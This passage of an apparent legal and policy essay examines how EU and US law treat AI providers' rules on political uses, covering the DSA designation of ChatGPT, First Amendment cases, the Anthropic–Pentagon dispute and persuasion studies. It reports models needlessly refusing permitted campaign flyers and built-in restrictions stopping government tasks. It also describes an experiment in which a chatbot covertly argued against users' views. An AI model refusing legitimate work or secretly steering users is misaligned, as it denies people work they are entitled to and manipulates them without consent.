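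The narrower reading fits the text better, and under it most refusals by a model are not content moderation. No court appears to have decided the point. The question matters because Article 15 requires companies to report the number and type of their moderation measures, the error rates of their automated tools and the complaints that succeeded. If refusals count, OpenAI would have to publish figures that outsiders now try to estimate with a few thousand test prompts. Otherwise, a provider could replace a classifier with training that has the same effect, and the blocked requests would no longer appear in its reports.

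### Search engine, platform or publisher?

The case for calling ChatGPT a search engine rests on the broad definition in Article 3. It covers services that let people search, in principle, all websites by entering a query in any form, and that return results "in any format", which includes a written answer. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), which urged the designation in February, argues that a service should be classified by what it does, not by whether it displays a list of links. Lorente and Gardhouse find support in recital 119 of the EU's AI Act, which mentions chatbots that search the web and combine the results into a single answer.

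They go further and argue that ChatGPT is a search engine even when it doesn't search. They reason that it was trained on much of the internet and retrieves what it learned to meet the same need for information. This stretches the definition too far. A model that answers from its training alone doesn't search any websites, and their reasoning would also make a well-read librarian a search engine. The DSA also counts people as active users of a search engine only if they see information that the service has indexed, and the numbers inside a model are not an index in any ordinary sense.

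The argument for calling ChatGPT a platform is strongest for custom GPTs and shared material, but it fails for ChatGPT's answers. Hacker and colleagues point out that the model, not the user, produces the text. Lorente and Gardhouse cite their work and agree that the output does not meet the definition of hosted content.

According to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, João Pedro Quintais, a law professor in Amsterdam, thinks ChatGPT combines the functions of a search engine, a platform and something close to a publisher of its own content. The DSA has no category for the publisher-like function.

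The Next Web also argues that the label "platform" would have given OpenAI valuable protection from liability. Hosting services are generally not liable for illegal content that users store with them until they know about it, so OpenAI might have claimed that ChatGPT's answers were users' content. This danger seems exaggerated, because the exemption covers only information that users provide, and recital 18 excludes information from the provider itself. Calling ChatGPT a platform because of its custom GPTs would not have changed who wrote its answers. The label "search engine" did not help Google in the Munich case about its AI overview either.

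A service can therefore fall into more than one category. Under recital 15, each set of rules applies to the parts of the service that it covers. ChatGPT can be a search engine when it looks up a candidate and a hosting service when it stores the chat. It can also be, in effect, the author of a false statement about that candidate.

### Does the designation cover a conversation about politics?

Searching and conversation can be hard to separate in political uses of ChatGPT. According to Politico's reporting, summarised by The Next Web, the DSA should now cover a request to name the candidates in a local election but may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the law, objected that ChatGPT is "much more than a search engine" and that the strictest duties don't cover risks from the chatbot itself.

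In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) read the designation more broadly. They note that the figure of 159.1 million counts only users of the search function, and that most conversations need not involve a search. But the Commission doesn't appear to have separated ChatGPT's functions in its decision. Article 34 also requires a very large service to assess risks from "related systems", and they think the chat function could be one.

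Their reading is more workable. A user may ask ChatGPT who is running for mayor, then how the incumbent voted on the hospital, and then for a leaflet about that vote. The first answer probably draws on a web search, the second may, and the third reuses what the first two found. If the DSA covered only answers that draw on a web search, a mistake about the vote could fall within it in the second answer and outside it in the leaflet, even though the same model wrote both in the same conversation.

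This argument has limits. The Commission can designate a product for just one of its functions, as it did with Snapchat, whose designation Vermeulen and Lemoine themselves mention covers its social network but not its private messages. And a leaflet that ChatGPT writes entirely from the user's notes has little to do with search. When news of the designation broke in early September, experts told Politico that they could not say exactly what OpenAI had to do without the full text of the decision. The Commission's first requests for information will probably do more than the designation itself to settle what OpenAI must do.

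### Assessing risks to elections

OpenAI must have carried out a risk assessment under Article 34 by the time the new duties begin. It must repeat the assessment at least once a year, and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks covered. These risks include the spread of illegal content and negative effects on health, minors and public security. The risks relevant to politics are negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes" and on fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and media pluralism.

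This brings refusals under the DSA even if they are not content moderation. The assessment covers the design of the service and its algorithmic systems, its terms, and how the company enforces them. If ChatGPT wrote flyers against some governments but not others, that could affect free expression, whatever the cause. OpenAI must also consider regional and linguistic differences, so testing only in English would not be enough if the model were more evasive in Hungarian.

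Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks, but leaves the choice of measures largely to the company. A company may change its terms, moderation, algorithms or interface, or prominently mark realistic fake images. OpenAI's practice of turning certain election pictures into cartoons could count as a stronger version of such marking.

Recital 90 recommends that companies, where appropriate, design these measures with help from independent experts, civil society and the groups most affected. OpenAI could easily follow this recommendation by holding a consultation before it next revises its campaign rules, but it has no firm duty to do so because the recommendation appears only in a recital.

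### Auditors and researchers

Every very large service must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor gives a positive, positive with comments, or negative opinion on whether the company has met its duties. Those duties include Article 14, so in principle an outside auditor will have to judge whether OpenAI enforces its ban on campaigning proportionately. If the opinion is negative or comes with comments, OpenAI has a month to set out how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so.

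A company must publish its risk assessment and the audit within three months of receiving the audit report, but it may remove confidential passages. If OpenAI's first audit takes the full year, its assessment of the risks to elections in early 2027 may not appear until 2028.

Researchers may learn more through Article 40, which lets those vetted by a national regulator request internal data to study risks to society in the EU or the measures against those risks. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. For ChatGPT, they could request the figures on campaign-related sanctions and appeals that OpenAI's headline totals leave out, and data on how often the model refused requests about each party.

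OpenAI could ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose confidential information or weaken its security. A list of prompts its classifiers missed might well justify an amendment, but a count of closed accounts should not. Early experience with such requests has been discouraging. PPC Land reports that Germany's regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025 and that researchers had withdrawn six of them.

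A separate provision gives researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, access to publicly accessible data on very large services. This is useful on a social network, where anyone can see the posts. It is less clear what the provision covers in ChatGPT, which writes a new answer for each person. Researchers would gain most if it allowed them to send thousands of test prompts through the ordinary app, but an answer that doesn't exist until somebody asks for it may not count as publicly accessible data.

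The Commission and the Irish regulator can demand internal data from OpenAI and require it to explain how its algorithms work and how it tested them. They could use this information to try to find out whether a pattern of refusals came from training or from a deliberate rule, which the Oversight Board could not establish from outside.

### Pressure to restrict and pressure to allow

A provider's duties on elections and on expression can conflict. If OpenAI concluded that a party could use ChatGPT to send thousands of misleading messages to voters in a close election, its ban on scaled campaigning would already address that risk, and Article 35 lists stricter terms among its measures. Under Recital 84, companies should even pay attention to content that is legal but misleading. The ban would still formally be a private rule, but OpenAI would have a public duty as a reason to keep or extend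 it. Balkin's "new-school" regulation works in much the same way.

But the ban also stops honest campaigns, including small ones that can't afford writers. OpenAI has to treat that effect as a risk too. Its measures must take particular account of fundamental rights and, under recital 86, they should avoid unnecessary restrictions on the use of a service. A regulator could ask why OpenAI needs to forbid a chatbot that identifies itself as an AI when Anthropic allows one. If a label and a rule against deception reduced the risk about as well as a complete ban, the ban would be hard to call proportionate.

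On paper, this improves on the NetzDG, which had no fine for deleting too much, but companies probably still face more pressure to restrict speech than to allow it. A false polling date in an answer from ChatGPT would lead to a screenshot, a headline and perhaps a letter from the Commission. None of this would happen if ten thousand people gave up after a refusal. PPC Land's survey of the enforcement record, which includes fines against X, Temu and AliExpress, mentions no penalty for suppressing lawful speech.

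A risk assessment could correct this if it counted needless refusals as well as harmful answers, as Anthropic's election test already does in a simple form. An auditor could expect OpenAI to do the same, using prompts about European parties and in European languages. Without such figures, a company can reduce one risk by increasing the other and report only the improvement.

DSA enforcement will be too slow to help a campaign that loses its account three weeks before a vote. Investigations typically take 18 to 24 months, according to Verfassungsblog. It also points out that the Commission, which enforces the Act, is a political body, which makes it harder to shield cases from political influence. That concern is especially strong when the Commission judges which political messages put an election at risk.

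### The AI Act and the rules on political advertising

Two other EU laws apply more directly to campaigns. One, the AI Act of 2024, classifies a system as high-risk if it is intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. Its maker must then meet requirements such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. Tools whose output voters never encounter directly, such as software that plans canvassing routes, are exempt.

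Whether the EU's AI Act classifies a system as high-risk depends on the purpose its provider gives it, including in instructions and advertising. OpenAI's ban on campaigning therefore helps to keep ChatGPT out of the high-risk category. A firm that builds a chatbot to win over undecided voters could take on the duties for high-risk systems, even if it rents the model from another company. The Act's 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these rules. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a firm planning such a chatbot has to check which date now applies.

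The AI Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission began enforcing this in August 2026. According to The Next Web, the Commission's expert group has concentrated on dangers including large-scale manipulation, biological weapons and loss of control over AI. An influence operation might count as a systemic risk, but a model's refusal to criticise a government almost certainly would not.

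The EU's regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Political ads must carry a label and disclose who paid for them and which election they concern. Campaigns may use personal data to target political ads online only if people have given explicit consent for that purpose, and they may not build profiles from sensitive data such as political opinions. Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU before the regulation took full effect, citing the difficulty of complying.

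The regulation can also be stricter than a provider's own policy. Anthropic, for example, no longer forbids honest voter targeting. But if a campaign sends tailored letters written by Claude as online advertising in the EU and uses personal data to choose the recipients, it still needs the recipients' consent.

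## How far can US governments shape or punish a provider's rules?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts governments, not private companies. A user in Ohio whose chatbot refuses to write a flyer has no constitutional claim against the provider, but the provider may have one against Ohio if the state orders it to make the chatbot write the flyer. Providers' rules are therefore better protected from government interference in the US than in the EU, where OpenAI must weigh how its rules affect free expression. US governments can still influence those rules through purchases, investigations and threats.

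### Why users can't sue and providers can

The First Amendment restricts only government, a principle lawyers call the state action rule. In *Manhattan Community Access Corporation v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court applied it to a nonprofit that ran New York's public-access television channels and had suspended two producers after they made a film criticising it. The city had chosen the nonprofit, and state rules required it to accept programmes on a first-come, first-served basis. The court still held, by five votes to four, that the nonprofit was a private body and the producers had no First Amendment claim. An AI provider has even weaker ties to government, since no city appointed it.

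The First Amendment can bind a private company only in narrow cases, such as when the company performs a function traditionally reserved to the state, or when the government compels it or works jointly with it. Writing flyers has never been reserved to the state. In 2020, a federal appeals court rejected the argument of PragerU, a conservative video producer, that YouTube had become a public forum because so many people used it.

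The First Amendment may restrict the rules a public body sets for a chatbot it deploys. If a state university gave its students a chatbot and wrote a system prompt forbidding criticism of the governor, the students could at least argue that the First Amendment applied to the prompt. The university might reply that the chatbot's answers were the university's own speech. Either way, the provider's training of the model would remain private conduct.

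### Does training a model count as editing?

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) is the most important Supreme Court case on private rules for online speech. Texas had barred large social networks from removing posts based on viewpoint, and Florida had barred them from banning political candidates. The court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But a majority said that a network that selects and arranges posts under its own standards is engaged in expression, much like a newspaper editor. A state may not override those choices to achieve what it considers a better ideological balance.

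A law requiring ChatGPT to write campaign emails for every candidate would closely resemble the Texas law. People at OpenAI adopted the ban on scaled campaign messaging, and the company's model composes the text, whereas Facebook only arranges what others have written. On both points, OpenAI's claim seems at least as good as Facebook's.

A state could reply that the emails go out under the candidate's name, so nobody would take them for OpenAI's opinion. In 2006, the Supreme Court let the government require law schools to admit military recruiters, partly because students could tell the recruiters' message from the school's. But the *Moody* majority held that social networks do not lose their protection just because nobody attributes a post to them. The reply might work better for a ghostwritten leaflet than for a social media feed, but a state would be unwise to rely on it.

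*Moody* applies less clearly to trained behaviour than to a written rule. In *AI + 1A* (2026), Barthold argues that the case protects a company's choice of training data, its goals for the model's conduct and its guardrails. This argument is persuasive when people made the choice and wrote it down, as Anthropic did in deciding that Claude should be even-handed. It is less persuasive for Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusal to write flyers against Xi Jinping, because Anthropic has no published rule against such flyers and may never have wanted one.

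Justice Barrett, who joined the *Moody* majority, raised this problem in a separate opinion. She asked whether "a human being with First Amendment rights made an inherently expressive choice" if a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it decide which posts qualify, according to *Is AI Chatbot Output Protected Speech Under the First Amendment?*, an online guide to the case law. The majority also left open how to treat feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply none of the company's own standards.

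OpenAI treats its models' departures from the Model Spec as defects, so it would find it very hard to defend an accidental refusal in court as an editorial decision. A state law aimed only at accidental refusals might therefore survive a court challenge that would defeat a law aimed at deliberate ones. But outsiders can rarely tell whether a refusal was accidental, and a company could make an accidental refusal its policy by announcing that it approved of the result.

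### What courts have ruled about AI outputs

The first prominent ruling came in May 2025, in a lawsuit by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. Judge Conway of the federal court in Orlando drew on Barrett's opinion and was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. But she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* calls the decision a "punt". The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

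Another law firm's summary, Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?*, contrasts this with a Georgia state court ruling that suggested a chatbot's output could be expressive. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, OpenAI is now making a First Amendment defence in a suit brought by a widow. She says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University that killed her husband.

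In August 2026, a federal court in San Jose ruled against several large technology companies in a case about their platforms. Techdirt's scathing article on the decision, *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), interprets the ruling as protecting companies when they block speech but not when they recommend it. If other courts adopted that distinction, a provider might have a stronger claim to First Amendment protection when its model refuses to write a flyer than when it writes one. But writing text on request is neither blocking nor recommending, so the ruling may have little bearing on chatbots.

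*Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), filed by the free speech group FIRE in the Character.AI case, argues that if the First Amendment does not protect AI output, the government will have almost limitless power over what people may learn from AI or create with it. The EFF, a digital rights group, gives the example of a ban on chatbots that criticise the administration.

That example probably overstates the danger. Even if the provider had no rights in the output, a ban on critical answers would still infringe users' right to read them, and Judge Conway let Character.AI invoke that right. Strangely, this means a company can rely on its users' rights to resist the state even though users have no such rights against the company.

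Providers have also begun to challenge state laws directly. In July 2026, xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against tools that digitally undress people in pictures. In a post collected in Masnick and Gellis's *strict scrutiny*, Masnick condemns such tools but considers the law far too broad. A ruling on when a state may ban what an image generator can produce would also matter for pictures of candidates, though the case itself isn't about politics.

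### Neutrality as a condition of sale

Even if a government can't order a provider to be politically neutral, it can refuse to buy models it considers biased. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It bars agencies from buying models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", as Roytburg reports in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating* (2025).

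The order requires language models that agencies buy to follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking includes acknowledging uncertainty. Neutrality means developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, so a partisan speech written at a user's request would be acceptable. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma and gives no example from the political right.

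The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Agencies must ask vendors for information including an acceptable use policy, a description of the model and a way for users to report biased answers. They may ask for more, such as system prompts and bias test results. A vendor can do much of what the guidance requires by disclosing how its model works, which makes it milder than the order's title suggests. It also means that federal buyers now read usage policies as evidence of how a vendor's model will behave.

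The case for such conditions is straightforward. An agency that uses a model to summarise public comments on a new regulation needs summaries that treat supporters and opponents alike. Taxpayers of every party pay for the model, and a vendor that dislikes the terms can sell to someone else. The order also says the government should be reluctant to regulate models that companies sell on the private market.

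The opposing view is that the government's purchases influence the AI systems other customers get. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt accuse the administration of pressing companies to align their AI systems with viewpoints it finds acceptable, as it has pressed broadcasters and universities. They consider the United States the most speech-protective of six major jurisdictions for generative AI, but call its lead fragile. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had publicly accused Anthropic of promoting liberal ideology. A vendor that reads such remarks alongside the order may conclude that the safest way to be neutral is to have its AI give answers the administration likes.

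There is weak evidence of a wider effect. In November 2025, Anthropic published bias scores for its own and rival models and said it had rewritten Claude's system prompt so that Claude would avoid, among other things, unsolicited political opinions. That change reached ordinary users as well as officials. But according to a correction to Roytburg's article, Anthropic had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, well before the order. The order may have made that existing effort more visible or urgent.

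In 2013, the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what its money paid for, but could not use it to dictate what the groups professed outside the funded work. By that reasoning, an agency may insist on neutral answers from the model its staff use, but it should not require the same of the version that a campaign volunteer uses at home.

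This works only if the vendor can give the government a different version from everyone else's. Writing a separate system prompt for government customers is cheap, but training a separate model is expensive. If an agency's demands affect training, the vendor therefore has a commercial reason to give everyone the government's version, even though no official asked it to.

### Letters from an attorney general

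State attorneys general can pressure a provider without a government contract or a new law. In July 2025, Missouri's then attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last of five recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey suggested that such answers might be deceptive under the state's consumer protection law and demanded internal records on how the companies' chatbots select and rank information. Microsoft received a letter even though its chatbot had reportedly declined to rank the presidents.

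Consumer protection law could properly apply if a company advertised a neutral chatbot while secretly training it to favour one party. But a ranking of presidents is an opinion, and no test could show that placing a president fifth rather than fourth was deceptive. *Moody* also makes it hard for a state to penalise a company for a balance of answers that officials disagree with.

A company may have to spend heavily on lawyers before it can make that argument, and federal courts have disagreed about when it may sue. In 2022, a federal appeals court in California turned away Twitter's attempt to stop an investigation by the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, because his demand for documents had no force until a judge enforced it. In 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld an order that stopped Paxton's investigation of Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, because the investigation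 was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. A provider may therefore have a better chance of early relief if it has clear evidence of a political motive rather than only a suspicion.

### When does criticism become a threat?

Officials may criticise a chatbot as harshly as they like, but *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) bars them from coercing private parties to punish or suppress views the government dislikes. The National Rifle Association, a gun rights group, accused Maria Vullo, New York's top financial regulator, of pressing insurers to drop it after a school shooting. According to its complaint, she told executives at Lloyd's, an insurance market, that she would be less interested in Lloyd's other infractions if it stopped doing business with gun groups.

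The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that, if this was true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. Officials may try to persuade a company, but may not coerce it in order to punish or suppress someone's views. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts look at the official's words and tone, her power over the company, whether the company took the words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences. A White House adviser who calls Claude "woke" is expressing an opinion. If the adviser offered to end an investigation once Claude became kinder to the president, that would look much more like *Vullo*.

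Four weeks later, *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) showed how little this may help ordinary users. Two states and five individuals claimed that the Biden administration had pushed social networks to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The court held, six to three, that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because they had not tied particular restrictions on their posts to particular officials or shown that the same thing was likely to happen again. The networks had often acted on policies they already had. Because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the court did not decide whether officials had violated the First Amendment.

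Such a link would be still harder for a chatbot user to prove, since even the Oversight Board couldn't establish why models refused some flyers. A user with one screenshot would have to show that an official's demand changed how a particular model was trained and that this training caused the refusal. The provider would be better placed to prove pressure, but if it has already given in, it may prefer to keep quiet. As with Balkin's collateral censorship, the person whose speech is blocked often can't challenge the threat that led to it.

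### The Pentagon and Anthropic's usage terms

Anthropic challenged the government in 2026, and two federal courts reached opposite results. Its policy for the Pentagon was already looser than its ordinary rules but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

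The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with the company. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk, a category that covers sabotage of government systems.

On 27 August, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The Pentagon was free to choose another vendor, but it went far beyond that when it tried to cut Anthropic off from private firms. She cited *Vullo* in rejecting the argument that a contract dispute involves no protected speech.

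A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. It agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company. But it found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of what the company said. According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the dissenting judge did not decide the First Amendment question but thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion.

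Both courts relied on the order of events. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI for years and still won a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Judge Lin pointed out that the usage restrictions were old too, and that the government had worked with them for two years without treating them as a security risk. Timing can't show whether the government was reacting to the refusal or the criticism, because Amodei refused the contract term and publicly criticized the government in the same statement on 26 February.

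Other evidence about the role of speech is also mixed. A Pentagon memo partly attributed the supposed risk to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which makes it hard to believe that speech played no part. But Hegseth's announcement repeated the demand for unrestricted access, and the Pentagon had kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January.

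The two rulings also concern different measures. Judge Lin reviewed the president's order, the ban on contractors and a designation under one statute, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed a designation under another. AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* attributes the courts' earlier split in the spring partly to this difference. The government stressed the same difference after its loss in California, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

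Neither court held that usage terms are themselves protected speech. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had joined a brief arguing that Claude's design is expression and that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing to change it. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) more cautiously argues that retaliating against a company for refusing to be complicit in something is not automatically retaliation for speech, though officials' remarks about a "woke company" suggest that it was here. Judge Lin's ruling rests on Anthropic's public statements about its terms, so a company that kept the same terms but said nothing publicly would have a weaker case.

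Supporters of the Pentagon focus on its needs as a customer. Thayer, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), objects that a military customer can't make plans that depend on a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. The D.C. Circuit took this concern seriously and noted that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from performing tasks for government users. One such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model, and Judge Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with how Anthropic fixed the problem.

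The same questions could arise over political speech if a security agency wanted Claude to pick out newspaper articles for a foreign government to censor, which Anthropic's policy forbids. Under either ruling, the agency could buy a different model. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, it might also be able to exclude Anthropic from its supply chain, if it could show a security risk and cite the contract as its reason. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* says contractors may become more careful about making disputes with the Pentagon public.

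On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the request was still pending in November. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal against Judge Lin's decision.

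### Laws against election deepfakes

States have regulated some of the same content as providers' usage policies. More than two dozen have passed laws on deceptive AI-generated media in elections, and these laws usually target the people who distribute it. Some require a label, and others ban certain deepfakes in the months before an election.

The most important legal challenge was to two California laws. In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted a fake campaign advertisement in which a synthetic imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". California then passed one law against distributing materially deceptive election content and another requiring large platforms to block or label it. Kohls sued, as did X and others.

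A federal judge struck down both laws in August 2025. The law on distribution violated the First Amendment because it restricted political speech, including parody, far more than necessary. It allowed labeled parody, but the label had to be as large as the biggest text in the video, and a label that size would have filled the screen in Kohls's case. The law on platforms conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects them from many lawsuits.

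Minnesota's law, which makes it a crime to spread certain deepfakes to influence an election, survived an early challenge for procedural reasons. In January 2025, a judge found that Kohls, who labels his videos as parody, was not at risk from the law, and that a state legislator who had joined the suit had waited too long. X challenged the law that April.

A private company can therefore forbid what California could not. ElevenLabs' 2024 rules banned imitations of candidates' voices, and Midjourney bans all campaign images. Neither company had to show a court that its ban was no broader than necessary. A satirist who wins a case against the state may still have no major voice or image generator to use.

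On its election page, OpenAI supports two Senate bills. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (S. 1213) would prohibit people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates in connection with a federal election. The ban would probably face a challenge like the one in California, though it would not apply to people who share a fake by mistake. The Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act (S. 2346) would only require a federal commission to write voluntary guidelines for election offices. Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. As OpenAI describes them, neither would limit what a provider may forbid its users to write.

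## Are restrictions on political uses justified?

US law leaves AI companies largely free to restrict political uses, and German and EU law allow many restrictions too, but that doesn't settle whether the companies should impose them. The case for caution is that a model can produce lies, invented supporters and tailored arguments faster and more cheaply than people can, and society hasn't had time to adjust. A campaign with three employees could hold a hundred thousand conversations with voters in an evening. OpenAI cites the need for time in explaining its ban on scaled campaign messaging.

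Restrictions on deception are easier to justify than restrictions on persuasion, because campaigns exist to change voters' minds. A leaflet that wins people over with accurate arguments harms only the opposing candidate. Evidence that models persuade well is therefore not enough to justify a ban. The models would also have to mislead voters, wear them down, or give some campaigns an advantage their rivals can't match.

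### How persuasive are the models?

The largest persuasion study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. In it, 76,977 adults in the UK each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, then rated it again. Compared with a control group, the more persuasive of two versions of GPT-4o moved opinions by almost 12 points, and Grok 3 by 9. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to it remained.

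In these experiments, giving the model personal information about the participant added less than one point to its persuasive effect, although many people fear that AI will tailor its arguments to each voter. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked better, but made it less accurate. The researchers used a model they had checked against professional fact-checkers to rate 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% as accurate. When they told the newer GPT-4o to pack in information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a chatbot with all the most persuasive settings would shift opinions by about 16 points and make 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30%, or six or seven, would be inaccurate.

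The false claims don't seem to explain why the models were persuasive. When the researchers told a version of Llama to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. A campaign would therefore lose little by sticking to the truth, which is a good argument for rules against deception. But the campaign might have to check every sentence, since a model can add errors that nobody asked for.

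Lin and colleagues tested arguments for real candidates in a study that *Nature* published at the same time. Before the 2024 US election, they randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Patricia Waldron's summary for Cornell University, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026), the Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

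In all three countries, the chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. A company that evenly enforced a ban on false claims could therefore punish conservative campaigns more often, for errors its own model had made.

Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the effect lasted a month, and they estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The chatbot effect is hard to compare with that estimate because someone can move four points on a preference scale and still vote for the same candidate. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), so telling voters that they are talking to an AI may do little to make it less persuasive.

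Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared models with stronger human persuaders in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which reports two experiments with 19,145 participants. In the first, four commercial models argued that unauthorised immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. The models raised support by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate.

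*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as people, the models did no better than coached debaters. After five to ten months, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

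People can change their opinions without acting on them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether talking to a model made people more likely to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. It raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, with the gains concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The methods that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures, so studies of opinion may be a poor guide to how effective get-out-the-vote messages would be.

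These experiments measured what happens once people are in a political conversation, which they may never start on their own. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use by giving 3,160 registered voters a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's version secretly argued against the user's opinion of a universal basic income whenever the subject was relevant to the conversation. Support for paying everyone $1,500 a month moved by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance. In another group, one openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points. Four in ten people in the first group never saw the chatbot mention basic income, even though the researchers had added news stories and conversation starters to create openings.

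That experiment tested secret steering by a company. A campaign that texts voters can raise the subject itself, but it needs them to read past the first line. Together, the experiments give some support to OpenAI's ban on campaign chatbots, because long conversations persuade best. They give less support to its ban on segmented messages that a person has reviewed, because tailoring adds little and models lose their edge over skilled people in short messages. OpenAI could still argue that even a tiny effect could matter if a campaign reached millions of people in a close race.

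Voters can also get bad advice when no campaign is involved. Shortly before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority compared the recommendations of four chatbots with those of established online voting guides. More than half the time, the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first, largely regardless of the views they were given. The authority warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice.

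Few people seem to ask for such advice. Velez and colleagues cite figures showing that requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, though that could still be a lot of voters. The Dutch result is a good reason for a provider to stop its model from recommending parties, or at least to test the recommendations, but it doesn't justify stopping a volunteer from using it to write a leaflet for one of those parties.

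### What happened in the 2026 midterms?

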